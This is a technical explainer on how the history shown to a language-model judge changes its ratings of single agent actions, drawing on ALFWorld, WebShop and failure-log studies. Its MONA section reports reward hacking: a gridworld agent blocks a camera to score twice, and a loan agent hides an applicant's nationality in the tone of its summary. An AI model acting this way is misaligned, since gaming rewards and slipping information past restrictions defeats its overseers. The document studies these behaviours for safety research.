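# How the history shown to a language-model judge changes its rating of a single agent action

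## What a step rating is and what the judge is shown

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a search, editing a file or clicking a button. A surrounding program, the harness, executes each action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the usual definition of a trajectory (also "transcript" or "trace"): the complete record of one attempt, including its outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The outcome is the final state of the environment, which may not match the agent's account. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

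A step judge is a language model that receives some or all of a trajectory, plus a question about one action in it, and returns a score or label for that action, called the step rating. Developers use step ratings to pick the best of several runs and to train agents. The rating depends on both the action and the rest of the prompt. For example, a judge may approve an action when shown only the last three steps, but mark it as a waste of time when shown the whole run.

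### Why rate single actions

Checking whether the whole run succeeded is simpler than rating each action. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Often the only reward is for success at the end. GRPO, a common RL method, compares several runs of the same task and gives every action in a run the same credit.

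Giving one reward for a whole run works badly when runs are long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how RL methods assign credit, puts agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns; in one software-engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it. And if every attempt at a task fails, they all get the same reward, so comparing them gives no training signal. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, trained a small model with eight attempts per task. In the first round, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks. Step ratings can still separate the useful actions in such runs from the idle ones.

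There is also a safety argument for rating steps, and it puts much more weight on the rating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval as a defence against multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through a sequence of actions its designers would not want. Ordinary RL trains the agent to choose, in each situation sᵢ, the action a that maximises

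r(sᵢ, a) + E[ γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

where r is the reward for one action, γ is a discount on later rewards, and E averages over the ways the run may continue. Everything after the plus sign rewards the agent for setting up later gains, including gains from tricks that nobody has noticed. MONA drops that part and maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward. The approval term rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, and a step judge can provide this estimate. The agent still learns to plan, but only in ways the overseer can recognize as useful.

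One of the tests was a gridworld in which a camera ends the episode once a box drops into a hole. An agent can score twice by blocking the camera. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the released results and found a final hacking rate of 91.5% for ordinary RL and 0% for MONA.

With MONA, an error in the rating becomes an error in training. Suppose two actions earn no immediate reward, but one truly improves prospects by 0.6 and the other by 0.4 (invented figures). If the judge overrates the weaker action by 0.3, it gets 0.7 and the agent learns to prefer it. Ordinary RL would eventually take the poorer results into account, but MONA's objective has no term for them. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval in the gridworld, the fully myopic agent did the intended thing less consistently. Heath replaced the exact approval with trained classifiers, and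 the best run showed no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour, against 99.9% with exact approval. Heath attributes the shortfall to too little training, since that run had 1,536 training steps and the original had about a million, so the result is weak evidence about how much imperfect ratings reduce intended behaviour.

MONA also restricts what the judge may see, so that its approval does not depend on what actually happened after the action. In a loan-application task, an agent had to summarise an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary. Farquhar and colleagues tried computing the approval by letting a frozen model finish the run and scoring its decision. The agent went back to encoding the nationality in the summary, this time through its tone.

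### The rating as a function

Write a trajectory as a goal g followed by actions and results: g, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, and so on, where oₜ is what the environment returned after action aₜ. The step rating is then

yₜ = J(g, Vₜ, aₜ, q, f)

where J is the judge, Vₜ the view (the part of the trajectory, raw or summarised, that goes into the prompt), q the question and f the answer format.

What a rating means depends on the question the judge is asked. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, asked the same models whether the task would succeed after an action and whether the action helped achieve the goal. For an idle action in a successful run, the right answer is yes to the first question and no to the second. Answer formats also differ. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of judge verdicts on agent runs, the judge writes a critique and then a yes-or-no label for whether there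 is an error. A decision model returns a typed answer, such as a probability of yes, and no prose. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, use the values 0, 0.5 and 1. They added 0.5 for mistakes an agent can recover from, because existing judges often scored such exploratory steps as fatal errors. One example is guessing a column name and learning from the error message that it does not exist.

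The notation also varies in where a step ends. Liu and colleagues end the history at the action aₜ and leave out its result oₜ. Qiu and colleagues treat the reasoning, the action and the result as one step, so their judge sees a command's output when rating it. These are rather different tasks for a search or a test run, which is useful only for what it returns. In MONA's terms, the output is already a consequence of the action.

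### Five ways to show one run

The following coding run is invented. The goal is to repair a date-parsing function so that a failing test passes.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the code for the function | Two hits: an old copy and the live file |
| 2 | Open the old copy | Source code |
| 3 | Edit the old copy | Saved |
| 4 | Run the test | Still fails |
| 5 | Search the code for the function | The same two hits |
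| 6 | Open the live file | Source code |
| 7 | Edit the live file | Saved |
| 8 | Run the test | Passes |

Suppose the judge has to rate step 5. The prefix view contains the goal, steps 1 to 4 with their results, and the search itself, but nothing after it. The judge can see the repetition. A window shows only a fixed number of steps. With a window of three, the prompt contains steps 3, 4 and 5: an edit, a failed test and a search, which looks like sensible debugging. The hindsight view contains all eight steps, so the judge also learns that the agent opened the right file next and completed the task. Fan and colleagues also add a last line stating whether the run succeeded.

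Truncation means leaving out part of the trajectory to shorten the prompt. A window cuts steps by their position, but a developer can also cut long tool outputs wherever they occur. Without the output of step 1, the prompt shows that the agent searched but not what it found. Condensing replaces raw steps with short summaries. "The agent located the function and edited it, but the test still fails" is a fair summary of steps 1 to 4, but it omits that the edit went into the wrong file.

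Even with the hindsight view, the judge sees only a log. Qiu and colleagues describe silent errors, where code runs without complaint but produces a wrong result. A judge that could run its own code selected correct solutions more often than one that only read the text. Zhang proves more generally that logs may not show which of two actions is better. In the proof, a hidden coin flip determines which action the agent takes, and every run succeeds. No log records what the other action would have done, so the logs are equally consistent with action 1 being better or worse on average, and more history would not settle which.

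### When a rating ought to move

History can be evidence about the action being rated. The search at step 5 is wasteful only because step 1 had already found both files, and a judge can know this only if the prompt includes step 1. So if the rating drops when the judge sees the full prefix instead of three steps, the drop is an improvement rather than a bias.

Liu and colleagues give a single illustrative case, a household run in which the agent looks around twice in a row. JEV, a commercial decision model, rated the second look 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the prompt contained only the prefix, and 0.23 when it contained the whole trajectory. Both prompts included the first look, and nothing later in the run was relevant to the second, so there was no reason to change the rating.

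A change in rating is warranted if a careful reader of the two views, given the same question, would have made it too. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea for judges of single texts by separating edits that change the correct verdict from edits that don't. Invariance S is the probability that the judge's verdict stays the same when it should, and sensitivity R is the probability that it changes when it should. The paper proves that neither number constrains the other. For example, a judge that always returns the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0. Seven judges, asked whether scientific claims overreached their evidence, scored S = 0.945 and R = 0.319. They were not rating steps, but a step judge tuned only for stability could also fail to change its rating when it should.

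Applying this idea here takes some care because Chen and colleagues edit the text being judged. When only what the judge is shown changes, the action and its real worth stay the same, but the evidence about them changes. Adding step 1 to the window should lower the rating of step 5. Adding a note that another judge gave step 4 two points out of ten should not change that rating, unless the note carries information that the log lacks.

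Much also hangs on the question. If the judge has to say whether the search command was well formed, step 1 is irrelevant and any movement is unwarranted. Step 3 is a harder case. Editing the old copy was perhaps a reasonable guess at the time, and step 4 then showed that it had achieved nothing. A lower rating in hindsight is right if the question is whether the edit helped, and wrong if the question is whether the edit was reasonable given what the agent knew. (Whether a later step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as an error itself depends on the labelling rule.)

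### Measuring stability and accuracy

Suppose human labellers have marked each step of the coding run, and a judge has scored each one from two views. These numbers are invented too.

| Step | Human label | Score from three-step window | Score from prefix view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | helped | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | did not help | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | did not help | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4 | helped | 0.60 | 0.60 |
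| 5 | did not help | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 6 | helped | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 7 | helped | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 8 | helped | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The mean shift is the average score under one condition minus the average under another. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses it to measure the influence of earlier scores. From the prefix to the window, the mean shift is 0.58 divided by 8, or about 0.07. This measure can mislead because increases and decreases cancel out. If a judge raised four ratings by 0.3 and lowered the other four by 0.3, the mean shift would be zero.

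Rank shift measures this reordering. Liu and colleagues rank a trajectory's actions by score under each view and take the absolute difference between each action's rank and its rank under the prefix view. They average these differences within each trajectory, then across trajectories. In the example, step 5 moves from eighth place to third and five other steps each drop one place, so the rank shift is (5 + 5)/8 = 1.25. Adding 0.1 to every score would not change the ranks. It might not affect training either, because for their household tasks Fan and colleagues subtract the mean rating across all runs of a task before using the ratings, which removes a uniform rise.

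The rate of changed verdicts applies when the rating is a label, or a score that a cut-off turns into a label. For the same set of scores, one verdict in eight changes between the two views when the cut-off is 0.5, and none changes when it is 0.79.

None of these measures tells which view gave the better ratings. For that one needs agreement with human labels, and the plain percentage flatters a judge when one label is common. In *SeekJudge* (2026), a work on judging computer-use agents, only about 500 of roughly 5,000 labelled steps are errors. A judge that passed every step would be right 90% of the time and find no errors at all. *SeekJudge* therefore uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how many flagged steps are real errors) and recall (how many real errors the judge flags). Cohen's kappa corrects for chance in another way:

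κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. With the cut at 0.5, the window judge approves all eight steps. It agrees with the labellers on five of them, which is exactly what chance predicts, so κ = 0, and its F1 on the unhelpful steps is 0. From the prefix view the judge agrees on six steps, κ is about 0.38, and F1 is 0.5, because it flags one of the three unhelpful steps and raises no false alarm.

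Human labels are also imperfect. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps (κ = 0.767). Figures like these, rather than 100%, are the right baseline for a judge's agreement with human step labels.

Repeatability is how consistently a judge gives the same rating when it receives an identical prompt again. If the window judge returned the same eight scores on five successive calls, its repeatability would be perfect even though it missed all three unhelpful steps on every call.

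Real judges can be consistent and still biased, at least when they compare texts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges with the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95 but still favoured a text for its position in the prompt. Qwen's rate of choosing a given position was 19 percentage points away from the even split expected of an unbiased judge.

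Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, found a starker case in Perplexity's decision model. Asked to pick the funnier of two texts, it changed its choice in 0.08% of cases when the request was repeated unchanged, and in 40.4% when they swapped an invented note about which text earlier readers had preferred. The other two models in their study, JEV and Clef Flash, changed between 1.7% and 3.2% of their choices when the request was repeated unchanged. If a judge that noisy changes 3% of its verdicts when shown a new view, the view may have had no effect.

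## Household tasks rated with more and less of the run visible

ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores. An agent reads a short description of its surroundings and types commands such as "go to microwave 1" to complete a task, for example putting a clean sponge on a cart. Liu and colleagues used it to measure how much a judge's rating of a step depends on the history it is shown. They kept the judge, the action and the question the same, and changed only how much of the run the prompt included.

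The experiment used six judges. JEV, Perplexity's Decider v1.2 and OpenAI's GPT Decisions are decision models. The rest were general language models that had to answer in the same form: GPT-6 Luna, and Qwen3.8-27B in two set-ups. In one set-up Qwen wrote a probability as text, and in the other the score came from the probabilities it gave to the words "Yes" and "No". No judge wrote out any reasoning before answering. The prompts contained the agent's actions and the environment's replies, but not the agent's reasoning or any label for success. The judges had to decide whether the action had made a useful contribution toward the goal. They were told that later failure does not cancel earlier progress and that later success does not make a detour useful.

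### Six views of 2,849 actions

The main experiment covered 167 runs with 2,849 actions, about 17 per run. Liu and colleagues started with the shortest view, the prefix view, then added the immediate feedback (the environment's reply to the action), and then 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the remaining run.

With feedback added, JEV's rank shift from the prefix view averaged 1.95 places per action. With the whole run visible, it averaged 3.30 places. Two random orderings of 17 actions differ by an average of (17² − 1)/(3 × 17) ≈ 5.6 places per action, so JEV's hindsight ranking was still related to its prefix ranking, but the shift was more than half of what unrelated rankings would produce. These figures cover only JEV because the appendix plots the other five judges' average shifts without giving numerical values.

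The shifts are probably larger than usual because the runs were not a random sample. They came from 116 situations that Liu and colleagues had picked because the agent was at the destination with an object it still had to clean, heat or cool. It could put the object down at once, which looks like progress but leaves the task unfinished. The later steps in such runs reveal a lot about the earlier ones, but they might reveal much less in a run without a tempting shortcut.

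### The heated mug

In one of these runs, the task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the mug there cold, took it out, heated it and put it back. These are JEV's ratings of all twelve actions in four of the six views.

| Step | Action | Prefix | With feedback | With half of the rest | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look around | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 2 | Look around again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
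| 3 | Go to the coffee machine | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 4 | Take the mug | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 5 | Go to the cabinet | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 6 | Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 7 | Take the mug out | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 10 | Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
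| 11 | Go to the cabinet | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 12 | Put the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

From the prefix alone, JEV rated putting the cold mug away at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20, although opening the microwave should have rated higher. Adding feedback widened the gap, to 0.90 and 0.18. The order reversed only when JEV saw the later steps, and with the whole run visible the ratings were 0.60 and 0.76. JEV rated the repeated look between 0.23 and 0.25 in all six views.

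When the judge sees the whole run instead of only the prefix, the rank shift for this run is 2.9, close to the average. Opening the microwave moves furthest, from last place to fourth. The repeated look falls three places, from ninth to last, because other actions overtook it, although its own rating dropped by only 0.02.

Rank shift counts both improvements and mistakes. The new ranking is better for the microwave. However, JEV raised its rating for placing the cold mug from 0.47 to 0.60 when it could see the successful ending, even though the agent had to undo that placement. It also lowered its rating for going to the coffee machine, where the agent picked up the mug, from 0.72 with the feedback to 0.44 with the whole run.

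The same doubt applies to a result for all six judges. Liu and colleagues had each judge rate the first action taken from the picked situation in runs that went on to succeed. Every judge's average rating was higher when the whole run was visible, with JEV's rising from 0.41 to 0.59. Liu and colleagues think hindsight lets judges recognise contributions they had missed. That is plausible, but a run can succeed even after the agent puts a cold mug in the cabinet, and rating that action higher would be an error.

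### Why feedback made the errors worse

JEV outputs no reasons, so any explanation is an inference from its ratings. The most likely one is that JEV rates an action by how well it matches the words of the task, and that feedback strengthens the match. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had JEV choose actions in ALFWorld and found that it tends to choose commands that name an object or place from the task description. JEV chose correctly 99% of the time when such a command was correct, but only 36% of the time when it was wrong.

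Liu and colleagues found the same tendency in their 116 situations. When JEV was asked to choose an action, it put 63.8% of its probability on the easy placement and 14.6% on steps toward the cleaning, heating or cooling that had to come first. When they deleted the placement from the goal, so that "put a heated mug on the side table" became "heat a mug", the required steps got 77.6%. JEV can evidently connect heating a mug with using a microwave, but including the easier half of the goal shifts probability away from the required steps.

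This would explain the ratings in the mug run. After step 6 the mug is in the cabinet, and the task asks for a mug in a cabinet. After step 8 the agent is standing at a microwave, which the task does not mention. The feedback view ends before the agent takes the mug out again, which is evidence against the cold placement, and before the mug gets hot, which is evidence for going to the microwave. Four actions follow step 8, so each added quarter of the remainder shows one more action. JEV rated step 8 at 0.19 when the visible run included opening the microwave, 0.40 when it also included the heating, and 0.46 and then 0.50 as the last two actions were added.

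Yang and colleagues got better choices from JEV by going one step further than this feedback and writing, next to each option, its outcome and a command that it would make possible. In one case, the agent held an unwashed butterknife that belonged in a drawer. When the researchers added a note to the option of going to the sink, saying that the agent could clean the knife there, JEV's probability for that option rose from 0.17 to 0.83. At the steps where the task's wording was misleading, accuracy rose from 36% to 79%.

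*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reports that JEV, which answers in a single pass, fails more generally on decisions that a language model gets right only by writing out intermediate steps. A hindsight view supplies many of those steps. If that is why it helps, a judge that reasons at length before answering should need hindsight less. The six judges here all answered without reasoning, so their results can't show whether this is true.

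### Will the task succeed, or did the action help?

Liu and colleagues also paired each of two questions with both the prefix and hindsight views, as *trajectory-judge* (2026) does for tool-use faults. The first question, already described, was whether the action helped. The second was how likely the agent was to complete the task within its remaining budget of actions if it took this action and then carried on as before.

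Once a run is over, the question about success has the same answer for every action in it. To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues took 462 ALFWorld runs and used the recorded states of the simulator to label two kinds of action. Milestones achieve a subgoal. No-ops leave the environment unchanged and tell the agent nothing new. JEV's mean ratings with the whole run visible were:

| Question | Milestones | Other actions | No-ops |
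|---|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed? | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 |
| Did the action help? | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 |

Within a single run, JEV rated milestones 0.36 above no-ops when asked whether the action helped, but only 0.05 above when asked about success. The other five judges also separated milestones from no-ops better when asked whether the action helped.

Comparing the ratings with labeled milestones comes closer to measuring accuracy than rank shift does, because the labels do not depend on any judge. For a run with four milestones, for example, Liu and colleagues checked how many were among the four top-rated actions. Even with the whole run visible and the better question, Decider v1.2 missed 36.5% of milestones and GPT-6 Luna missed 54.1%. The paper reports these figures only for the hindsight view, so it is unclear how much accuracy the longer view added.

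*CriticSearch* (2025), a method for training search agents, compares hindsight ratings with human annotations. Its judge was given the later steps and the correct answer to the search task. Without the correct answer, its ratings matched the annotations somewhat less well, but still better than ratings that gave every step the outcome of its run. The judge had the later steps in both cases, so the comparison does not isolate their effect.

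### Training on each kind of rating

Training provides better evidence for the hindsight view. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with GRPO plus JEV's ratings, once for each combination of view and question. The table gives the percentage of tasks the trained agents completed. WebShop is a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description.

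| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 72.8 ± 3.6 | 56.8 ± 3.8 |
| Prefix view, will it succeed? | 79.0 ± 3.6 | 67.7 ± 0.5 |
| Prefix view, did it help? | 78.3 ± 0.4 | 66.6 ± 0.2 |
| Hindsight view, will it succeed? | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.3 ± 1.5 |
| Hindsight view, did it help? | 82.9 ± 2.9 | 71.4 ± 0.7 |

The effect of hindsight depended on the question. On ALFWorld, showing JEV the whole run added 4.6 points when the question was whether the action helped, but took away 9.7 points when it was whether the task would succeed. When JEV saw only the prefix, the choice of question made little difference. This makes sense, because partway through a run the chance of success can change from one action to the next. On WebShop, the effect of hindsight depended less on the question, with a gain of 4.8 points for the question about helping and 0.6 for the question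 about success.

The agent trained on the best combination did especially well on ALFWorld tasks that require cleaning, heating or cooling an object before placing it. It completed 86.8% of them, at least 6.9 percentage points more than each of the other three JEV-trained agents. JEV completed only 14.7% of these tasks when it chose the actions.

The gain over outcome reward alone is less certain than it appears in the table. Liu and colleagues took that baseline from Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, rather than training it themselves, and there an ALFWorld run could last 50 actions instead of 30. If anything, the shorter limit puts the JEV-trained agents at a disadvantage in the test. But the baseline score also varies between laboratories. Fan and colleagues reran GRPO with the same small model and got 66.3% on ALFWorld, while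 *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 75.8%. That 9.5-point difference is almost as large as the 10.1-point gain. On WebShop the three baselines lie between 56.8% and 59.1%, so the 14.6-point gain there is much more certain.

The four JEV-trained agents can be compared without the baseline, but the differences between them may partly reflect luck in training. Each agent was trained once and evaluated three times, so the ± figures don't include variation between training runs. A difference of four or five points is therefore suggestive at best. The 13.6-point difference between the two questions asked in hindsight is harder to attribute to chance.

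Single actions can also be credited without a step judge. Feng and colleagues compare actions that different runs took from the same state, and score them by what followed. With the same small model, this method reached 86.7% on ALFWorld, above JEV's best result, though with the longer limit of 50 actions. On WebShop, its better variant reached 67.4%, below JEV's 71.4%.

Fan and colleagues provide some independent support for combining hindsight with a question about the action. They also used JEV, showed it the whole log plus the outcome, and asked whether each step had made progress. Success rose from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop, compared with baselines they trained themselves. They trained no agent on prefix ratings, so the improvement cannot be attributed specifically to showing JEV more of the run.

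A hindsight view lets the consequences of an action affect its rating, which MONA's approval scheme was meant to prevent. But JEV's ratings do not necessarily just repeat the outcome. In Fan and colleagues' ALFWorld data, actions without effect got the same ratings in successful and failed runs. Hindsight is also available only after the run, so a judge that has to block or replace an action before the agent takes it can use only the prefix.

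It is unclear how far these results extend beyond short text games. Liu and colleagues used two text environments, with at most 30 actions per run on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop. Software engineering runs are longer, and their steps depend on each other in more varied ways. The WebShop figures may not even carry over to new shopping requests, because Liu and colleagues used the standard split, in which Fan and colleagues found that about 91% of the evaluation goals also occur in training.

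### Which changes in the ratings reach training

A new view can change ratings without changing what the agent learns from them. For action t of run i, Liu and colleagues compute the training signal as

Aᵢₜ = Uᵢₜ + λ(yᵢₜ − ȳ), with λ = 0.5

Here Uᵢₜ is GRPO's usual signal from the outcome, yᵢₜ is the step rating, and ȳ is the mean rating over all actions in the eight runs of the same task. Subtracting the mean is called centring. Suppose a new view changes every rating by a common amount b, plus an amount dᵢₜ that depends on the action. The mean then changes by b + d̄, where d̄ is the average of the dᵢₜ, and the centred rating becomes

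(yᵢₜ + b + dᵢₜ) − (ȳ + b + d̄) = (yᵢₜ − ȳ) + (dᵢₜ − d̄)

The common amount b has dropped out. The rest of the change remains, and it alters the training signal by λ(dᵢₜ − d̄).

The mug run gives a realistic example if we treat it as the only run in its group. Its twelve actions have a mean rating of 0.51 when rated from the prefix and 0.62 when rated from the whole run. Subtracting the mean cancels this average increase of 0.11. The rating contributes λ(yᵢₜ − ȳ) to the training signal, and for three of the actions this term changes as follows.

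| Action | Rating, prefix | Signal, prefix | Rating, whole run | Signal, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | +0.14 | 0.60 | −0.01 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.76 | +0.07 |
| Look around again | 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.23 | −0.20 |

Training on prefix ratings would encourage the agent to put cold mugs away and avoid the microwave. Whole-run ratings would instead encourage it to use the microwave and almost remove the incentive to put cold mugs away. They also penalize the repeated look more, even though its rating barely changes, because the average rating is higher. The ratings' contribution is modest compared with Uᵢₜ when about half of the runs succeed, since Uᵢₜ is then roughly +1 or −1. When all eight runs fail, Uᵢₜ is close to zero and the ratings supply nearly the whole signal.

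Some shifts are constant within a run but differ between runs, and these do not cancel either. Suppose half of the actions in a group belong to successful runs, and a new view raises only those actions' ratings by 0.10. The group mean rises by 0.05, so every action in a successful run gains 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and every action in a failed run loses the same amount. The agent learns which runs succeeded, which it already learns from the outcome reward. Hindsight ratings for the question about success come close to this pattern, which probably explains why the agent learned so little from them on ALFWorld.

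Changing how much of the run the judge sees can also stretch the ratings, for example by doubling each rating's distance from the mean. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, this doubles the ratings' influence on training. Fan and colleagues divide the centred ratings by their standard deviation, which removes the stretch unless the ratings are so close together that a minimum divisor of 0.1 applies.

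At the start of WebShop training in Fan and colleagues' study, JEV's ratings averaged 0.46 for searches and 0.08 for purchases, with an overall mean of 0.20. The low ratings for purchases were fair, because the untrained agent was buying the wrong products. But subtracting the overall mean from every rating rewarded searches and discouraged purchases regardless of their quality. The agent learned to browse more and buy less, although it can succeed only by buying something. Fan and colleagues therefore compared each rating with the mean for that kind of action. A hypothetical purchase rated 0.15 is 0.05 below the overall mean but 0.07 above the purchase mean, so it now gets positive credit. If showing the judge more or less of the run shifted all purchase ratings by the same amount, this comparison would cancel that shift too.

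## Failure logs and the amount of earlier history

The ALFWorld experiments varied how much the judge saw of the run after an action. Failure logs, which are trajectories of runs that did not complete their task, provide evidence about the effect of showing the steps before it. Some of these logs are 130 steps long. The judge has to name the step that caused the failure. This is a verdict on the whole run rather than a step rating, but one way to reach it is to rate the steps one after another.

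*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this task and Who&When, a dataset of 184 failure logs from systems in which several agents take turns. Of these logs, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled for the specific question, and they have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose agents browse the web and read files, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

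Each log has a label for its decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, let the later steps follow from the correction, and call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The decisive step is then

t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

Three experts chose the labels by reading the logs and discussing doubtful cases until they agreed. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. Their instructions differed from the formula because they had to pick the agent with the most serious mistake, then that agent's earliest mistake. Suppose one agent makes a minor mistake at step 3 and another makes a worse one at step 9. If correcting the minor mistake alone would have saved the run, the correct label is step 3 under the formula but step 9 under the instructions.

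### Three reading procedures

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having a judge read a log.

| Procedure | What the judge sees at each call | What it has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | The whole log, in a single call | Which agent and which step caused the failure |
| Step by step | Steps 1 to i, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on | Whether step i contains an error that could hinder the solution |
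| Binary search | The current range of steps, at first the whole log | Which half of the range contains the critical mistake |

In the step-by-step procedure, each call asks for a step rating from the prefix view. The first "yes" ends the search and becomes the answer. Binary search keeps the half that the judge picked and repeats the question, so a 52-step log takes about six calls. By the last call the judge sees only two steps and none of the history before them. (The study's pseudocode describes a slightly different version, which shows only the first half of the range and asks whether it contains the error.)

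The main judge was GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The table gives the percentage of logs in which it identified the decisive step, with and without access to the task's correct answer.

| Procedure | Short logs, answer given | Short logs, no answer | Magentic-One logs, answer given | Magentic-One logs, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
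| Step by step | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Reading all at once was the best way to find the responsible agent, with 51% to 55% accuracy against 26% to 35% for step-by-step reading, but the worst way to find the step. Zhang and colleagues think the step accuracy is low because language models have difficulty retrieving a specific detail from a long context. The answer format may also contribute, because the all-at-once judge has to return a step number but the sample conversation in its prompt has no step numbers. The judge may therefore identify the right step and then miscount. When answers within two steps of the label counted as correct, reading all at once was more accurate on the Magentic-One logs, with 19.8% against 16.4% for step-by-step reading.

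The differences on the Magentic-One logs are also tiny in absolute terms. An accuracy of 8.8% means five logs, and 3.5% means two.

Step-by-step accuracy is a weaker measure of the quality of the step ratings than it seems. If an agent makes a real but minor mistake at step 4 and the decisive one at step 9, a judge that correctly flags step 4 stops before reaching step 9, and the log counts as a miss.

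### Why accuracy falls in longer logs

Zhang and colleagues sorted the Magentic-One logs into five levels by length: 5–17, 19–29, 31–49, 51–91 and 93–130 steps. Accuracy at naming the step fell as the logs got longer, most steeply for step-by-step reading, and was close to 0% for all three procedures on the longest level. Accuracy at naming the agent fell less.

A score near zero on the longest logs does not show that a long history confuses the judge. Longer logs have more steps to choose from, so a random guess is right 6% to 20% of the time at the first level but only about 1% of the time at the fifth. Each level also has fewer than 12 logs on average, so even a moderately good judge could score zero. A judge with 10% accuracy on the longest logs, ten times better than chance, would have a 28% probability of picking the wrong step in every one of 12 logs.

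Chance accuracy for a set of logs is the average of 1/T, where T is the number of steps in a log, and short logs dominate this average. Two logs with 4 and 100 steps have an average length of 52, but guessing finds the right step 13% of the time, not the 2% that 1/52 would give. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues found in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) that chance is about 5% on the Magentic-One logs, which also average 52 steps. For the short logs they put chance at 12.1%, well below the 19.1% in the original study.

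The stopping rule lowers step-by-step accuracy further. Suppose the judge flags the decisive step with probability h and flags each earlier step with probability f. If m steps come before the decisive one and the ratings are independent, the procedure finds it with probability

h(1 − f)ᵐ

On average, m is about 3 in the short logs and 15 in the Magentic-One logs. With invented values of h = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the procedure finds the step 51% of the time when m is 3 and 28% when it is 15, although the judge rates single steps equally well in both cases. Binary search also succeeds less often on longer logs, because it needs more calls and every call has to be right. If the judge picks the correct half 80% of the time, the search succeeds 41% of the time with four calls and 26% with six.

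One of Zhang and colleagues' results fits this account. They had the judge first name the responsible agent from the whole log, then check only that agent's steps one by one. Accuracy on the Magentic-One logs rose from 7.9% to 12.3%, perhaps because the judge had fewer opportunities for a false alarm, but that is a gain of only two or three logs.

Counting near misses as correct doesn't remove the problem either. With a tolerance of five steps in each direction, the three procedures scored between 34% and 43% on the Magentic-One logs. That tolerance covers 11 steps, a third of the median log.

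### Newer results on the same logs

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues repeated the three procedures with GPT-4o and with GPT-5 and compared them with later methods. They tested on half of the logs (63 short ones and 29 from Magentic-One), averaged the results over three random splits, and did not provide the correct answers.

| Method | Model | Short logs | Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | none | 12.1 | 5.1 |
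| All at once | GPT-4o | 14.8 | 6.9 |
| All at once | GPT-5 | 18.5 | 4.6 |
| Step by step | GPT-4o | 20.6 | 13.8 |
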